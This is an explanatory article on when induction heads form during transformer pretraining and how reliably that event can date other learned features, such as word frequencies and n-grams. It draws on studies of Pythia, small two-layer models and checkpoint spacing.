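# Induction head formation as a timing landmark for other features in transformer pretraining

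## The induction-head phase change and the bump in the loss

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability of that token coming next. Transformers with at least two layers form these heads abruptly, early in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on large amounts of ordinary text). Over the same short stretch, the model becomes much better at using the earlier part of a document to predict the later part, and the training loss, which otherwise declines smoothly, shows a small bump. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, documented this event in models of many sizes and called it "the phase change".

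Induction head formation is early, brief and easy to see, so it can serve as a landmark for when a language model learns other things during pretraining, such as which words are common, which words tend to follow which, how a verb relates to its subject, and how to pick up a task from a few examples. We can ask whether each of these forms before the induction heads, alongside them or after them. A harder question is whether those that form later need the induction heads or would have formed at that time anyway. Few studies set out to answer either question, so most of the evidence comes from work with other aims.

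### Tokens, layers and training time

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

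Inside a transformer, each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. A typical layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

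An attention head computes a query vector $q_t$ at the current position $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. The share of its attention that goes to position $s$ is

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the softmax makes the shares add up to one. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each position, weights it by these shares and writes the result into the residual stream at $t$. Where a head attends and what it carries away are therefore two separate matters, with separate weights behind them.

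Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it processes a text) that responds to an identifiable property of the text, such as a particular word or a plural noun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a feature must be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. Under this definition, a feature may also have a geometric shape other than a straight direction. Checking that a feature is causally relevant requires an intervention on the model.

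Training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the weights once on a batch of text. The small models of Olsson and colleagues trained on about 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, roughly a million tokens per step. Steps convert to tokens at a fixed rate only if the batch size stays constant, and it often doesn't. In the two largest models of the same study, the number of tokens per step increased partway through training, and step 2,000 in another laboratory's run may correspond to a quite different amount of text. Researchers know the order in which features form only from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during a run, so they can't see afterwards what happened between two checkpoints.

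### The induction circuit

Suppose a transformer must predict the next token in the sequence A B C A. A person who assumes that the pattern repeats will answer B. The transformer makes the same prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at B then contains the information that the current token is B and that A precedes it. Likewise, the stream at C contains the information that B precedes it.

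The induction head is in a later layer. At the second A, it forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches any position preceded by A. The head therefore attends to B and copies its identity to the current position, which shifts the model's output towards B. If B does come next, the same two steps lead to C. Barez and colleagues use this longer sequence, A B C A B, to show what changes in training. At early checkpoints, the model relies on token frequencies and gets no benefit from the earlier A B. After the phase change, it predicts C by attending back to the first occurrence.

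The rule works for any A and B, not just pairs memorised from the training text, so researchers can test for it with gibberish. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only copying could help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and its output raises the probability of that token. Its average attention to that token is its prefix-matching score.

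Induction heads need at least two attention layers because a key in the first layer depends on the token at its own position and holds nothing about the token before it. A single head can therefore attend to "B", but it can't attend to "whatever came after A" unless an earlier head has already moved information about A one place to the right. Elhage and colleagues showed that, with no attention layers, a transformer can do no better than bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. With one attention layer and no MLPs, it can also use "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token A changes the chance that C follows B. In their very small models, induction heads appeared only with two or more attention layers. Some induction heads in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, seem to work differently, passing along the position of the earlier A and then shifting it by one, which also takes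 two heads in sequence.

The textbook circuit accounts for most of what an induction head does in a tiny model. In a comment published alongside the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described how his group replaced the attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Substituting exact previous-token attention for the previous-token head recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The remainder includes some fuzzier matching.

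### What changes in the window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, one run each. Some had only attention layers, between one and six, and researchers could analyze these completely. Others had one to six layers with MLPs. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. A few models had an altered architecture that makes induction easier to learn.

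The study's main yardstick is the in-context learning score. "In-context learning" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean that a model picks up a specific task, say translation, from examples in its prompt. It can also mean, more broadly, that the loss falls as the model gets further into a text, because there is more to go on. Olsson and colleagues use the broad meaning and measure it as

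$$\text{score} = \text{loss at the 500th token} - \text{loss at the 50th token},$$

averaged over many texts. Strictly this comes out negative when a model learns from its context, but the paper reports the amounts with the sign turned round, and so does nearly everyone who talks about them.

The models had less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning before the phase change and about 0.4 after it. The rise took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (somewhat earlier in the small models), which for the large models is perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. The score then stayed about the same for the rest of the run, and a model with 13 billion parameters finished at about the same value as one with two layers. This is odd, because one would expect a model to keep getting better at in-context learning as it trains, and a much larger model to be much better at it. The large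 model does predict better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens of a text, and after that the two improve by similar amounts.

The choice of the 500th and 50th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, but it does not matter much. Before the window, the loss barely improves past the 50th token, while after the window it keeps falling well past that point, so other pairs of positions show the same pattern.

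Three other things happened in the same window:

- Individual attention heads, which until then had scored low on prefix matching, rose abruptly to high scores. These are the induction heads forming.
- The loss curve showed its bump. The word misleads a little, since the loss doesn't go up. It falls more steeply for a while than it did just before or does just after.
- The models' predictions began to change in a different direction. For each checkpoint the researchers recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to squeeze these long lists of numbers into two dimensions. Each model then traces a path as it trains, and the path makes a sharp turn during the phase change.

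The bump may look small on a typical loss curve because the curve averages over many tokens of every kind.

Learning arithmetic would leave no visible trace on the loss curve. A change that is visible there has to affect predictions very widely. According to the paper, the phase change is the only place in training where the curve is not convex. However, one six-layer model also had an unexplained spike in its loss, so a kink alone isn't enough to identify the phase change.

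Unlike deeper models, one-layer models form no induction heads, gain little in-context learning, and show no bump in the loss, and their path through the space of predictions makes no turn. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first diverge from that of a one-layer model at the bump. One would expect these differences if the phase change depends on heads in different layers working together, though one-layer models also differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

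### Which predictions get better, and which get worse

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were on tokens that the passage repeats.

The name "The Dursleys" occurs several times and takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The loss on that token drops sharply during the phase change, because the model can now use the name's earlier occurrences to predict its ending. At the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", the loss on "Potter" rises instead. "Mrs" has already occurred twice in the passage, both times followed by "Dursley", so a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" again.

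The second case is stronger evidence than the first, because a model that had started to copy would get worse at "Mrs Potter" in exactly this way, while one that was simply getting better at English would have no reason to. The paper offers this single passage only as an illustration, but the pattern of gains and losses is specific enough to tie the bump to copying and not just to general improvement.

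### Why the event invites use as a clock

Anyone who trains a language model records the loss, so looking for the bump requires no extra measurements. Checking for the heads takes only some random tokens and the attention patterns at each checkpoint. The event appeared in every model in the study with more than one layer. Step counts mean different things in different projects, but researchers can use this event as a common reference point and describe other features as forming before or after it.

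Induction heads also form alongside a sudden drop in loss in models trained on data other than ordinary text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers that had to label an item using labelled examples earlier in the same sequence. At first the network guessed at random between the two labels in the context. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as the second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. First-layer heads had helped directly with the task earlier in training, but by the end cutting their direct connection to the output made almost no difference. A component can evidently matter before induction heads form and stop mattering afterward, so a study that reports only when something first appears could miss this change.

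Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined contributions produced the sharp transition. A researcher who uses this transition as a timing landmark may therefore date it somewhat earlier or later by following a single head than by measuring the heads together.

### What else could explain the coincidence

As Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, none of the observations so far shows that induction heads cause everything else that changes in the window. Their main concern is a shared cause. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to compose its layers, so that a later head can use what an earlier one wrote into the residual stream. Induction heads need this, but so would many other mechanisms, which would then appear at about the same time as induction heads without depending on them.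 The concern is greater for larger models because they have room for many more kinds of composed heads.

This complicates using the phase change as a landmark. If a grammatical feature forms in the same window as the induction heads, a shared cause could explain the timing. The paper also reports experiments that alter the architecture or remove heads from small models, but these test in-context learning and don't cover grammar or meaning.

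The training setup is another possible source of coincidence. The main text of the paper reports that no scheduled change in the training settings lines up with the window. But according to its technical details, the small models' learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and their phase change falls at about 1 to 3 billion. A one-layer model on the same schedule shows no bump, so the ramp can't be the whole explanation, but it could well affect the timing. All the models on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order. Repeating the small-model runs on a dataset of books alone gave the same phase change, so a peculiar stretch of the data is unlikely to have caused it.

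After the window, the score stays flat at 0.4 nats, but new mechanisms may still be starting to contribute to it. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, and taking a further 0.4 nats off a lower loss is presumably harder.

The small models have 200 checkpoints each, one every 50 steps, and on these it is hard to dispute that the induction heads, the change in score and the loss bump appear together. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, with the step number doubling from one to the next. In those trained with a constant batch size, the relevant checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of them lies inside the window. The full-scale checkpoints are therefore too far apart to show which change came first.

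## How the landmark is dated, and how precisely

The date of the phase change depends on what a researcher measures and which point on the curve they count as the event. Neither choice mattered much for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, because their checkpoints were closely spaced. Public models have far fewer early checkpoints, so these choices can shift the date by a factor of three or more in training tokens.

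### Measuring single heads

The prefix-matching score has a simple formula. For a string of $n$ random tokens repeated once, with $A^{h}_{i,j}$ as the share of attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A^{h}_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

The token at position $i$ first occurred at position $i-n$, so the token that followed it is at position $i-n+1$. A head that always attended to that position would score 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses strings of 50 tokens and follows the best-scoring head in each model.

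Prefix matching is only half of the definition of an induction head, which must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered that probability. A head can also get a high prefix-matching score by chance if the context is very short. Aoyama and colleagues estimate that ruling out chance at the 1 percent level takes a score of about 0.72 with a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 with 16 tokens.

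Logit attribution measures the other half. A model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so one can pass that output alone through the model's final matrix to see how much the head adds to each logit. The measure compares what the head adds to the correct token's logit with what it adds to the logits of the other tokens in the test string. It leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, so it underestimates the effect of a head that works mainly through those layers.

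On ordinary text, the prefix-matching and logit-attribution scores correlate highly, and Aoyama and colleagues mostly report the first. The scores diverged on some of their artificial data, where the underlying process chose each token independently of the previous one but the sampling forced pairs of tokens to repeat very often. Models trained on these data had low prefix-matching scores but high logit-attribution scores, and they completed repeated pairs. Anyone relying on prefix matching alone would wrongly conclude that these models never learned to copy. Aoyama and colleagues have no explanation for the divergence and suggest that studying such heads could reveal another mechanism.

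### Measuring the whole model

Two further measures are based on the model's predictions on the same repeated strings rather than on its attention heads. Accuracy is the fraction of positions in the second copy where the model's top choice is correct. Mean rank is the average place of the correct token when the model's predictions are sorted from most to least probable.

Aoyama and colleagues plotted both alongside the two head-level scores for a 125-million-parameter model they trained from scratch. All four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the other three. This lag would be expected, because a model that has moved the correct token from last place among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to second still gets no credit for accuracy. In a run with very large batches, the model appeared not to have learned the task at all when judged by accuracy on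 repeated strings, but the correct token's mean rank improved abruptly.

The delay matters when the landmark is compared with another feature. Many tests of grammar or knowledge also count correct answers. If a researcher dates grammar by accuracy and induction by attention patterns, grammar may appear to develop later only because accuracy responds more slowly.

An advantage of the in-context learning score is that it uses real text. Olsson and colleagues chose their window by looking at how fast this score was changing. But the score reflects any use of distant context, whatever the mechanism. It also requires texts at least 500 tokens long, so it can't be used for many small experimental models.

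The loss bump is the easiest measure to obtain but the least specific. Every loss curve from the small models of Olsson and colleagues deviates slightly at step 4,750, when the researchers reduced the weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Someone with only the loss curves could mistake this deviation for a second event, since it occurs at the same step in all the models. The bump is useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine, but it's too vague to provide a date for comparison with other features.

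### Choosing a point on the curve

To date the emergence of induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching score, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They use the first knot, where the flat start meets the rise, as the date. Earlier studies that they cite used the first point above a fixed threshold or the steepest point of the curve.

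Suppose an induction-head score stays near zero until 1 billion tokens, climbs along an S-shaped curve, and levels off at 0.8 at 3 billion. The first knot falls near 1 billion. The curve is steepest at about 2 billion, where it also crosses a threshold of 0.4, while a threshold of 0.7 gives a date a little before 3 billion. If a grammatical feature follows the same curve, but one study dates induction heads by the first knot and another dates the grammatical feature by the steepest slope, the grammatical feature will seem to lag by about a billion tokens.

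The date given by a fixed threshold also depends on how fast the score rises, not only on when the rise starts. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens. With more repetition, the score rose more steeply, but the first knot did not move significantly, though with only a handful of models the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A threshold would have given a later date to the models whose scores rose more slowly, even if the rise had started at the same time in all of them. Larger batches also led to weaker induction heads at the end of training, and a model whose score levels off just below the threshold would get no date.

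The point of steepest slope depends on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale because so much happens early, and this puts the steepest point of the same rise later in training than a linear scale does. Finding that point also takes several checkpoints within the rise.

The first knot is probably the best of these rules for comparing the order in which things begin, although it depends on having enough checkpoints on both sides of the bend. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints across a billion tokens. They also trained six combinations of batch size and context length with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). The standard deviation of the knot across seeds ranged from about 2 to 16 percent of the number of updates. The three runs share the same checkpoint schedule, which may make them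 look a little more alike than they are, but chance differences between runs still seem to be a fairly small source of error.

### One head in Pythia 1B

Most research on when features form uses Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for studying training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 154 public checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks the heads of the 1-billion-parameter model through ten of these checkpoints. The strongest induction head in the finished model is L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero).

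Xu's test uses 2,000 strings of random tokens, each of which contains a pair A B and ends with a second A. A head's induction selectivity is its attention from the second A to the B, divided by a baseline for the other positions. A value of 1 means no preference, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50.

The other measure concerns the spectrum of the head's activations, that is, how varied its output is. Xu collects the head's output vectors at the second A into a matrix, computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, and defines the participation ratio as

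$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

A head that writes the same vector whatever the text has a ratio of 1. If its output is spread evenly over $k$ independent directions, the ratio is $k$. These are the values for L4·H4 at seven of the ten checkpoints:

| Training step | Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
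|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.134 | 2.58 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.536 | 27.35 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.073 | 13.21 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.291 | 48.05 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.971 | 35.62 | 150.7 |
| 143,000 | 299.892 | 28.29 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio has jumped by the 0.54-billion-token point in training, while selectivity first exceeds 50 at 6.3 billion tokens. Xu describes this as a roughly twelvefold lead, and finds that the ratio had risen by the time selectivity crossed 50 in all ten final induction heads sampled from three models.

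The head had evidently changed by the time of the jump, and its output now varied with the text, but it wasn't yet copying, so the jump isn't an early sign of induction in particular. At step 256 its attention to the B was only a fifth of the baseline, and by step 512, when selectivity had begun to rise, the participation ratio had fallen by half. Xu likewise treats the ratio as a general indicator of specialised computation. Ranking heads by it also picks out heads unrelated to induction, including the attention sinks that form later.

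The size of the lead is also very uncertain. The jump happened between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens and the crossing between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the ratio between the two dates could be anything from 2 to more than 40.

A separate test in the same paper helps to date the event more precisely. To measure how high selectivity can get by chance, Xu recomputed it with randomly chosen target positions, 500 times at each of five checkpoints. One checkpoint was step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), which the main series skips. The highest chance value there was 7.3, while the strongest head in the model scored 125 on the real target. Xu doesn't identify this head, so it may not be L4·H4, but at least one head was well past the threshold at a third of the token count from the main series. Twenty of the model's 128 heads were also above the 99th percentile of the chance values, though most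 of them may have been only slightly above it.

On its main series of checkpoints, the paper puts the point at which three heads exceed 50 at about 6 billion tokens. That figure is correct as the first sampled checkpoint where the condition holds, but it's too late as a date for the onset of induction. (The paper isn't entirely consistent here. One of its tables has a third of the final circuit in place by 0.5 billion tokens, which is hard to square with the text, where induction first appears at about 6 billion.)

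### The gaps between checkpoints

Xu writes that finer checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000 would be needed to separate events in this part of Pythia's training. Two already exist, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the public models have no others in that range. Biderman and colleagues saved each model at initialisation, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints around the phase change fall at 0.54, 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens. The amount of training nearly doubles between steps 512 and 1,000, which is when induction heads are forming fastest in the 1-billion-parameter model. This gap is several times larger than the variation in timing that Aoyama and colleagues found between random seeds.

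Every study that relies on these checkpoints has no measurements between steps 512 and 1,000. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), for example, tests how well Pythia models retrieve earlier text word for word. It covers models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters at 18 checkpoints each, none of them between those two steps.

Other open models are worse for this purpose. Xu puts the first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B at 2 billion tokens and that of OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, at 20 billion. Aoyama and colleagues give 4 billion for OLMo, probably because they mean a version trained with larger batches. In OLMoE, several induction heads are already above Xu's threshold at the first checkpoint, so the statement that induction forms there "at 20 billion tokens" can only mean that it had formed by then. OLMoE can therefore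 show that something formed after induction heads, but not before them.

Two other sets of models have early enough checkpoints, although Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family that did. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used both in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. The first, Parc-Pythia, is six runs of a 160-million-parameter model trained on about half a million tokens per step. The checkpoints they used double from step 10 to step 2,560 and end at step 4,000, so the last four fall at roughly 0.3, 0.6, 1.3 and 2 billion tokens. The second is a set of GPT-2 models in two sizes, with five runs of each. They examined these at steps 400, 800, 1,000 and 2,000, among others. Around the phase change, the Parc-Pythia checkpoints used in the study are no more closely spaced than Pythia's. Both sets include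 repeated runs, so a researcher can check whether an apparent order between two features holds up with a different seed. The obvious way to get much more closely spaced checkpoints is to train a small model and save it more often.

Numerical precision can also cause problems at the earliest checkpoints. Xu found that Pythia 1B's baseline attention values at these checkpoints are too small for 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves the selectivity ratios undefined, so Xu ran the model in 32-bit. Michaelov and colleagues did the same for all the Pythia models because of a known issue with the 16-bit precision used in training.

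### Learning-rate warm-up in the same window

Training runs usually begin with a warm-up, when the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) rises from near zero to its maximum. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the warm-up overlapped with the phase change, and the same may be true of Pythia. If Pythia's warm-up took 1 percent of the run, a common choice, it ended at step 1,430 of 143,000, after about 3 billion tokens and between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the learning rate also rose linearly, it was at 36 percent of its maximum at step 512 and 70 percent at step 1,000.

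A warm-up on this schedule would seriously confound claims that a feature forms during the phase change. Larger updates could speed up many kinds of learning at once, so unrelated features might rise together with the induction heads just because of the schedule.

The warm-up is less likely to determine when the induction heads themselves form. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on a billion tokens, with a learning-rate warm-up over the first 10 million. In the six combinations that they repeated with different seeds, the first knot came between about 20 and 430 million tokens, after the warm-up had ended. The same formula, based on batch size and context length, fits both these models and Pythia. Induction heads can therefore form abruptly at a constant or slowly falling learning rate, though an ongoing warm-up could well shift the timing slightly.

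The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in warm-up length. If the time at which a grammatical feature formed shifted with the warm-up but the time at which induction heads formed did not, the two would have coincided in the original run only because of its schedule.

Pythia's data order is a related concern, because all the models in the suite see the same text at the same step. Biderman and colleagues also trained every model size on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed, which allows a partial check. If a feature appears at the same step in both versions, its timing probably isn't due to a few unusual batches.

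### When an order can be claimed

Checkpoints date each event to an interval, from the last checkpoint at which it had clearly not happened to the first at which it clearly had. The order of two events is known only if their intervals don't overlap.

In Pythia 1B, L4·H4 shows no induction at step 256 and a selectivity of 3.9 at step 512. That is above the level of chance in all five of Xu's noise tests, where the 99th percentile never exceeded about 2. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which they fitted partly to this very model, implies an onset near step 400. The rise was well under way at step 1,000, with the strongest head at 125, and looks complete by step 3,000. For the onset of any other feature in this model, it follows that:

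- "before" requires the feature to be clearly present by step 256;
- "during" requires it to be absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000;
- "after" requires it to be still absent at step 3,000.

A feature that appears between steps 256 and 512 could have started before the induction heads or just after them. If it first appears at step 2,000 or 3,000, it could have formed late in the phase change or after it. The public checkpoints can't show which of two features came first if both formed between steps 512 and 1,000.

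These limits apply to one model and assume that both measurements come from the same run. Using a date from another model is risky, even if the date is expressed in tokens, because the point at which induction heads form changes with batch size and context length. The dates for the landmark and the other feature should also follow the same rule and, where possible, use the same kind of measure, with a chance level for each.

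Many studies report when a feature is strongest, but that date can't settle any of these claims because a feature that peaks at step 3,000 may have begun to form before step 256.

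## Word frequencies, n-grams and previous-token heads before the landmark

A language model already predicts far better than chance before it has induction heads. It has learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and it can finish many words from their first few letters. None of this requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current token in the document.

### Comparing a model with a table of counts

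An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens or words. A unigram model ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one, a trigram model from the last two, and a 5-gram model from the last four. These models all rely on counts over the whole training text, whereas an induction head relies on the current document.

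Word frequencies and bigrams need no attention layers, trigrams need one, and induction needs two, so we would expect a model to learn them in roughly this order. But we can't infer from the layer counts how much training separates one from the next.

One way to find out is to compare the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the one in a bigram table. If $\tilde q(t' \mid t)$ is the share of occurrences of token $t$ that token $t'$ follows in the training text, and $p(t')$ is the probability the model gives to $t'$ at a position where the current token is $t$, the cross-entropy is

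$$B = -\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t' \mid t)\,\ln p(t').$$

When the model's predictions match the n-gram table exactly, the cross-entropy between them reaches its minimum, which is the table's entropy. Any excess over that entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers also correlate the log-probabilities that the model and the table assign to a large set of words, or check whether the model's loss is unusually low on the last token of common n-grams.

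During pretraining, the similarity between a model's predictions and a bigram table typically rises, peaks and then declines. The decline can occur even if the model retains what it learned about bigrams, because as it uses more of the context, its predictions will differ from the table wherever that context is informative. Bigram learning begins before the peak, so if the peak comes before induction heads start to form, bigram learning began before they did.

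### Frequency first, then longer sequences

Neural networks learn simple statistics first in other domains too. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers initially rely on the mean and covariance of their inputs and use higher-order statistics only later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of Pythia models with unigram and bigram distributions. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the predictions moved away from both distributions later in training, and the larger models moved further.

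Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) followed five runs of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. According to the same summary, the model's predictions correlated best with word frequency at first, then with bigram probability, then with the probabilities of longer n-grams, up to at least 5-grams.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* tests this pattern much more widely, on 1,418 checkpoints. They come from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 small models that Michaelov and colleagues trained. The test set has more than 110,000 words, each the fifth or a later word in a sentence from the web that isn't in the models' training data.

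For each word, they computed its n-gram probability for *n* from one to five, using counts from the training text. They also measured its semantic similarity to the preceding words, by comparing its fastText vector (a fixed list of numbers that represents a word's typical company) with the average vector of its context. They then fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

$$\ln p_{\text{model}} = a + b_1 \ln p_{\text{1-gram}} + b_5 \ln p_{\text{5-gram}} + b_s\,\text{similarity}.$$

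All the variables are standardised, so one can compare the coefficients. The models pass through three phases:

- In phase 1, the coefficient on frequency rises steeply from about zero, and the one on similarity rises with it. The 5-gram coefficient stays near zero or dips slightly below it.
- In phase 2, the frequency coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
- In phase 3, all the coefficients change more slowly and begin to level off.

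When the frequency coefficient peaks, these three predictors explain 86 to 98 percent of the variance in the model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then falls but never drops below half, even in the largest models. It hardly changes on held-out words or when the n-gram counts come from a different corpus.

The correlations of the model's predictions with unigrams through 5-grams also peak in order of length. The similarity measure is harder to interpret, because similarity based on one set of word vectors has a correlation of almost 0.7 with word frequency. Its correlation with the model's predictions peaks at about the same time as that of frequency, while similarity based on vectors less tied to frequency peaks closer to trigrams. Similarity still has an effect after the regression accounts for frequency and 5-grams, but it is a crude measure of meaning.

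Michaelov and colleagues tracked predictions, not attention heads, so their results must be compared with a separate measurement of induction. In Pythia 1B, the three predictors explain at least half of the variance from step 64 onwards. Frequency dominates at that step, and the head that Xu followed shows no induction even at step 256. Word frequency therefore clearly comes before the landmark in this model. The peaks for longer n-grams are harder to place because they may fall in the same poorly sampled stretch of training in which the induction heads form.

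The timing of the phases varies between models, in both steps and tokens. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models did, even though they saw only a quarter as many tokens per step. The difference in training text may be part of the reason. The amount of training between the n-gram phases and the landmark may also vary.

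### The same order without attention

Michaelov and colleagues trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba is a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token, and RWKV is a modern recurrent network. Neither has attention heads like those in a transformer. For each random seed, all three architectures saw the same text at the same steps, so differences in data don't confound the comparison.

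All three went through the same phases in the same order. At every step from 80 onwards, their log-probabilities for the test words correlated at 0.93 or more across architectures and seeds. The progression from frequencies to longer n-grams therefore doesn't require attention heads, let alone induction heads. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

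The test was also poorly suited to detecting induction, because each item is a single sentence and few sentences repeat a distinctive pair of words. Newly formed induction heads would have little effect on the results, so the high agreement between architectures may not extend to long documents with many repeated names.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may force models through these phases, whatever their architecture. The consistency across three architectures supports this, but all three learned by gradient descent on English text, and the training method or the data could also contribute.

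### A two-layer model saved every ten steps

The order is easiest to see in a model small enough to save very often. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer, no MLPs, about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They saved it every ten steps and mostly analysed every hundredth step. The learning rate was constant, so warm-up, which complicates the timing in other models, can't have affected the results.

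They divided the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. Each step covers 102,400 tokens, which gives the token counts below.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens at the end (billions) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 | Common 3- and 4-grams; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 | Induction heads |
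| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 | No significant change found |

The model most resembles a bigram table at around step 900, when its cross-entropy with the table is 0.3 nats above the minimum possible. This means that on pairs drawn from the table, the model gives the second token about three quarters (as a geometric mean) of the probability that the table does. During this stage, the model gets better at predicting common continuations, such as "out" after "ab". The prefix-matching scores of the future induction heads don't start to rise until stage LM4, more than 7,000 steps later, so the model learns bigrams well before the landmark.

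Until the end of LM1, the model hardly uses token positions. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the positional embedding (the vectors that encode each token's place in the sequence) to zero, which barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. A bigram model needs only the current token, but a trigram model must also tell the previous token from the one before it.

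During LM2, the positional vectors come to lie nearly along a line. By step 6,400, a single direction accounts for 94 percent of their variance. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens.

The measure for longer n-grams is the loss at position $n$ of ordinary text divided by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. A higher ratio means that the model has improved on these n-grams more than on text in general. The ratio rose greatly for 3-grams and 4-grams during LM2.

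The n-grams are strings that are one token in GPT-2's vocabulary but several in the small model's, which is a tenth of the size. "Linux", for example, becomes "L", "in", "ux". Much of what the model learns in this stage is therefore how to finish words. Michaelov and colleagues count n-grams in whole words, so the two studies' 4-grams aren't equivalent.

A one-layer model trained in the same way most resembles the bigram table at the same checkpoint, step 900, when it also starts to use position and to improve on the same n-grams. One-layer models can't form induction heads, so these changes can't be early signs of an induction circuit.

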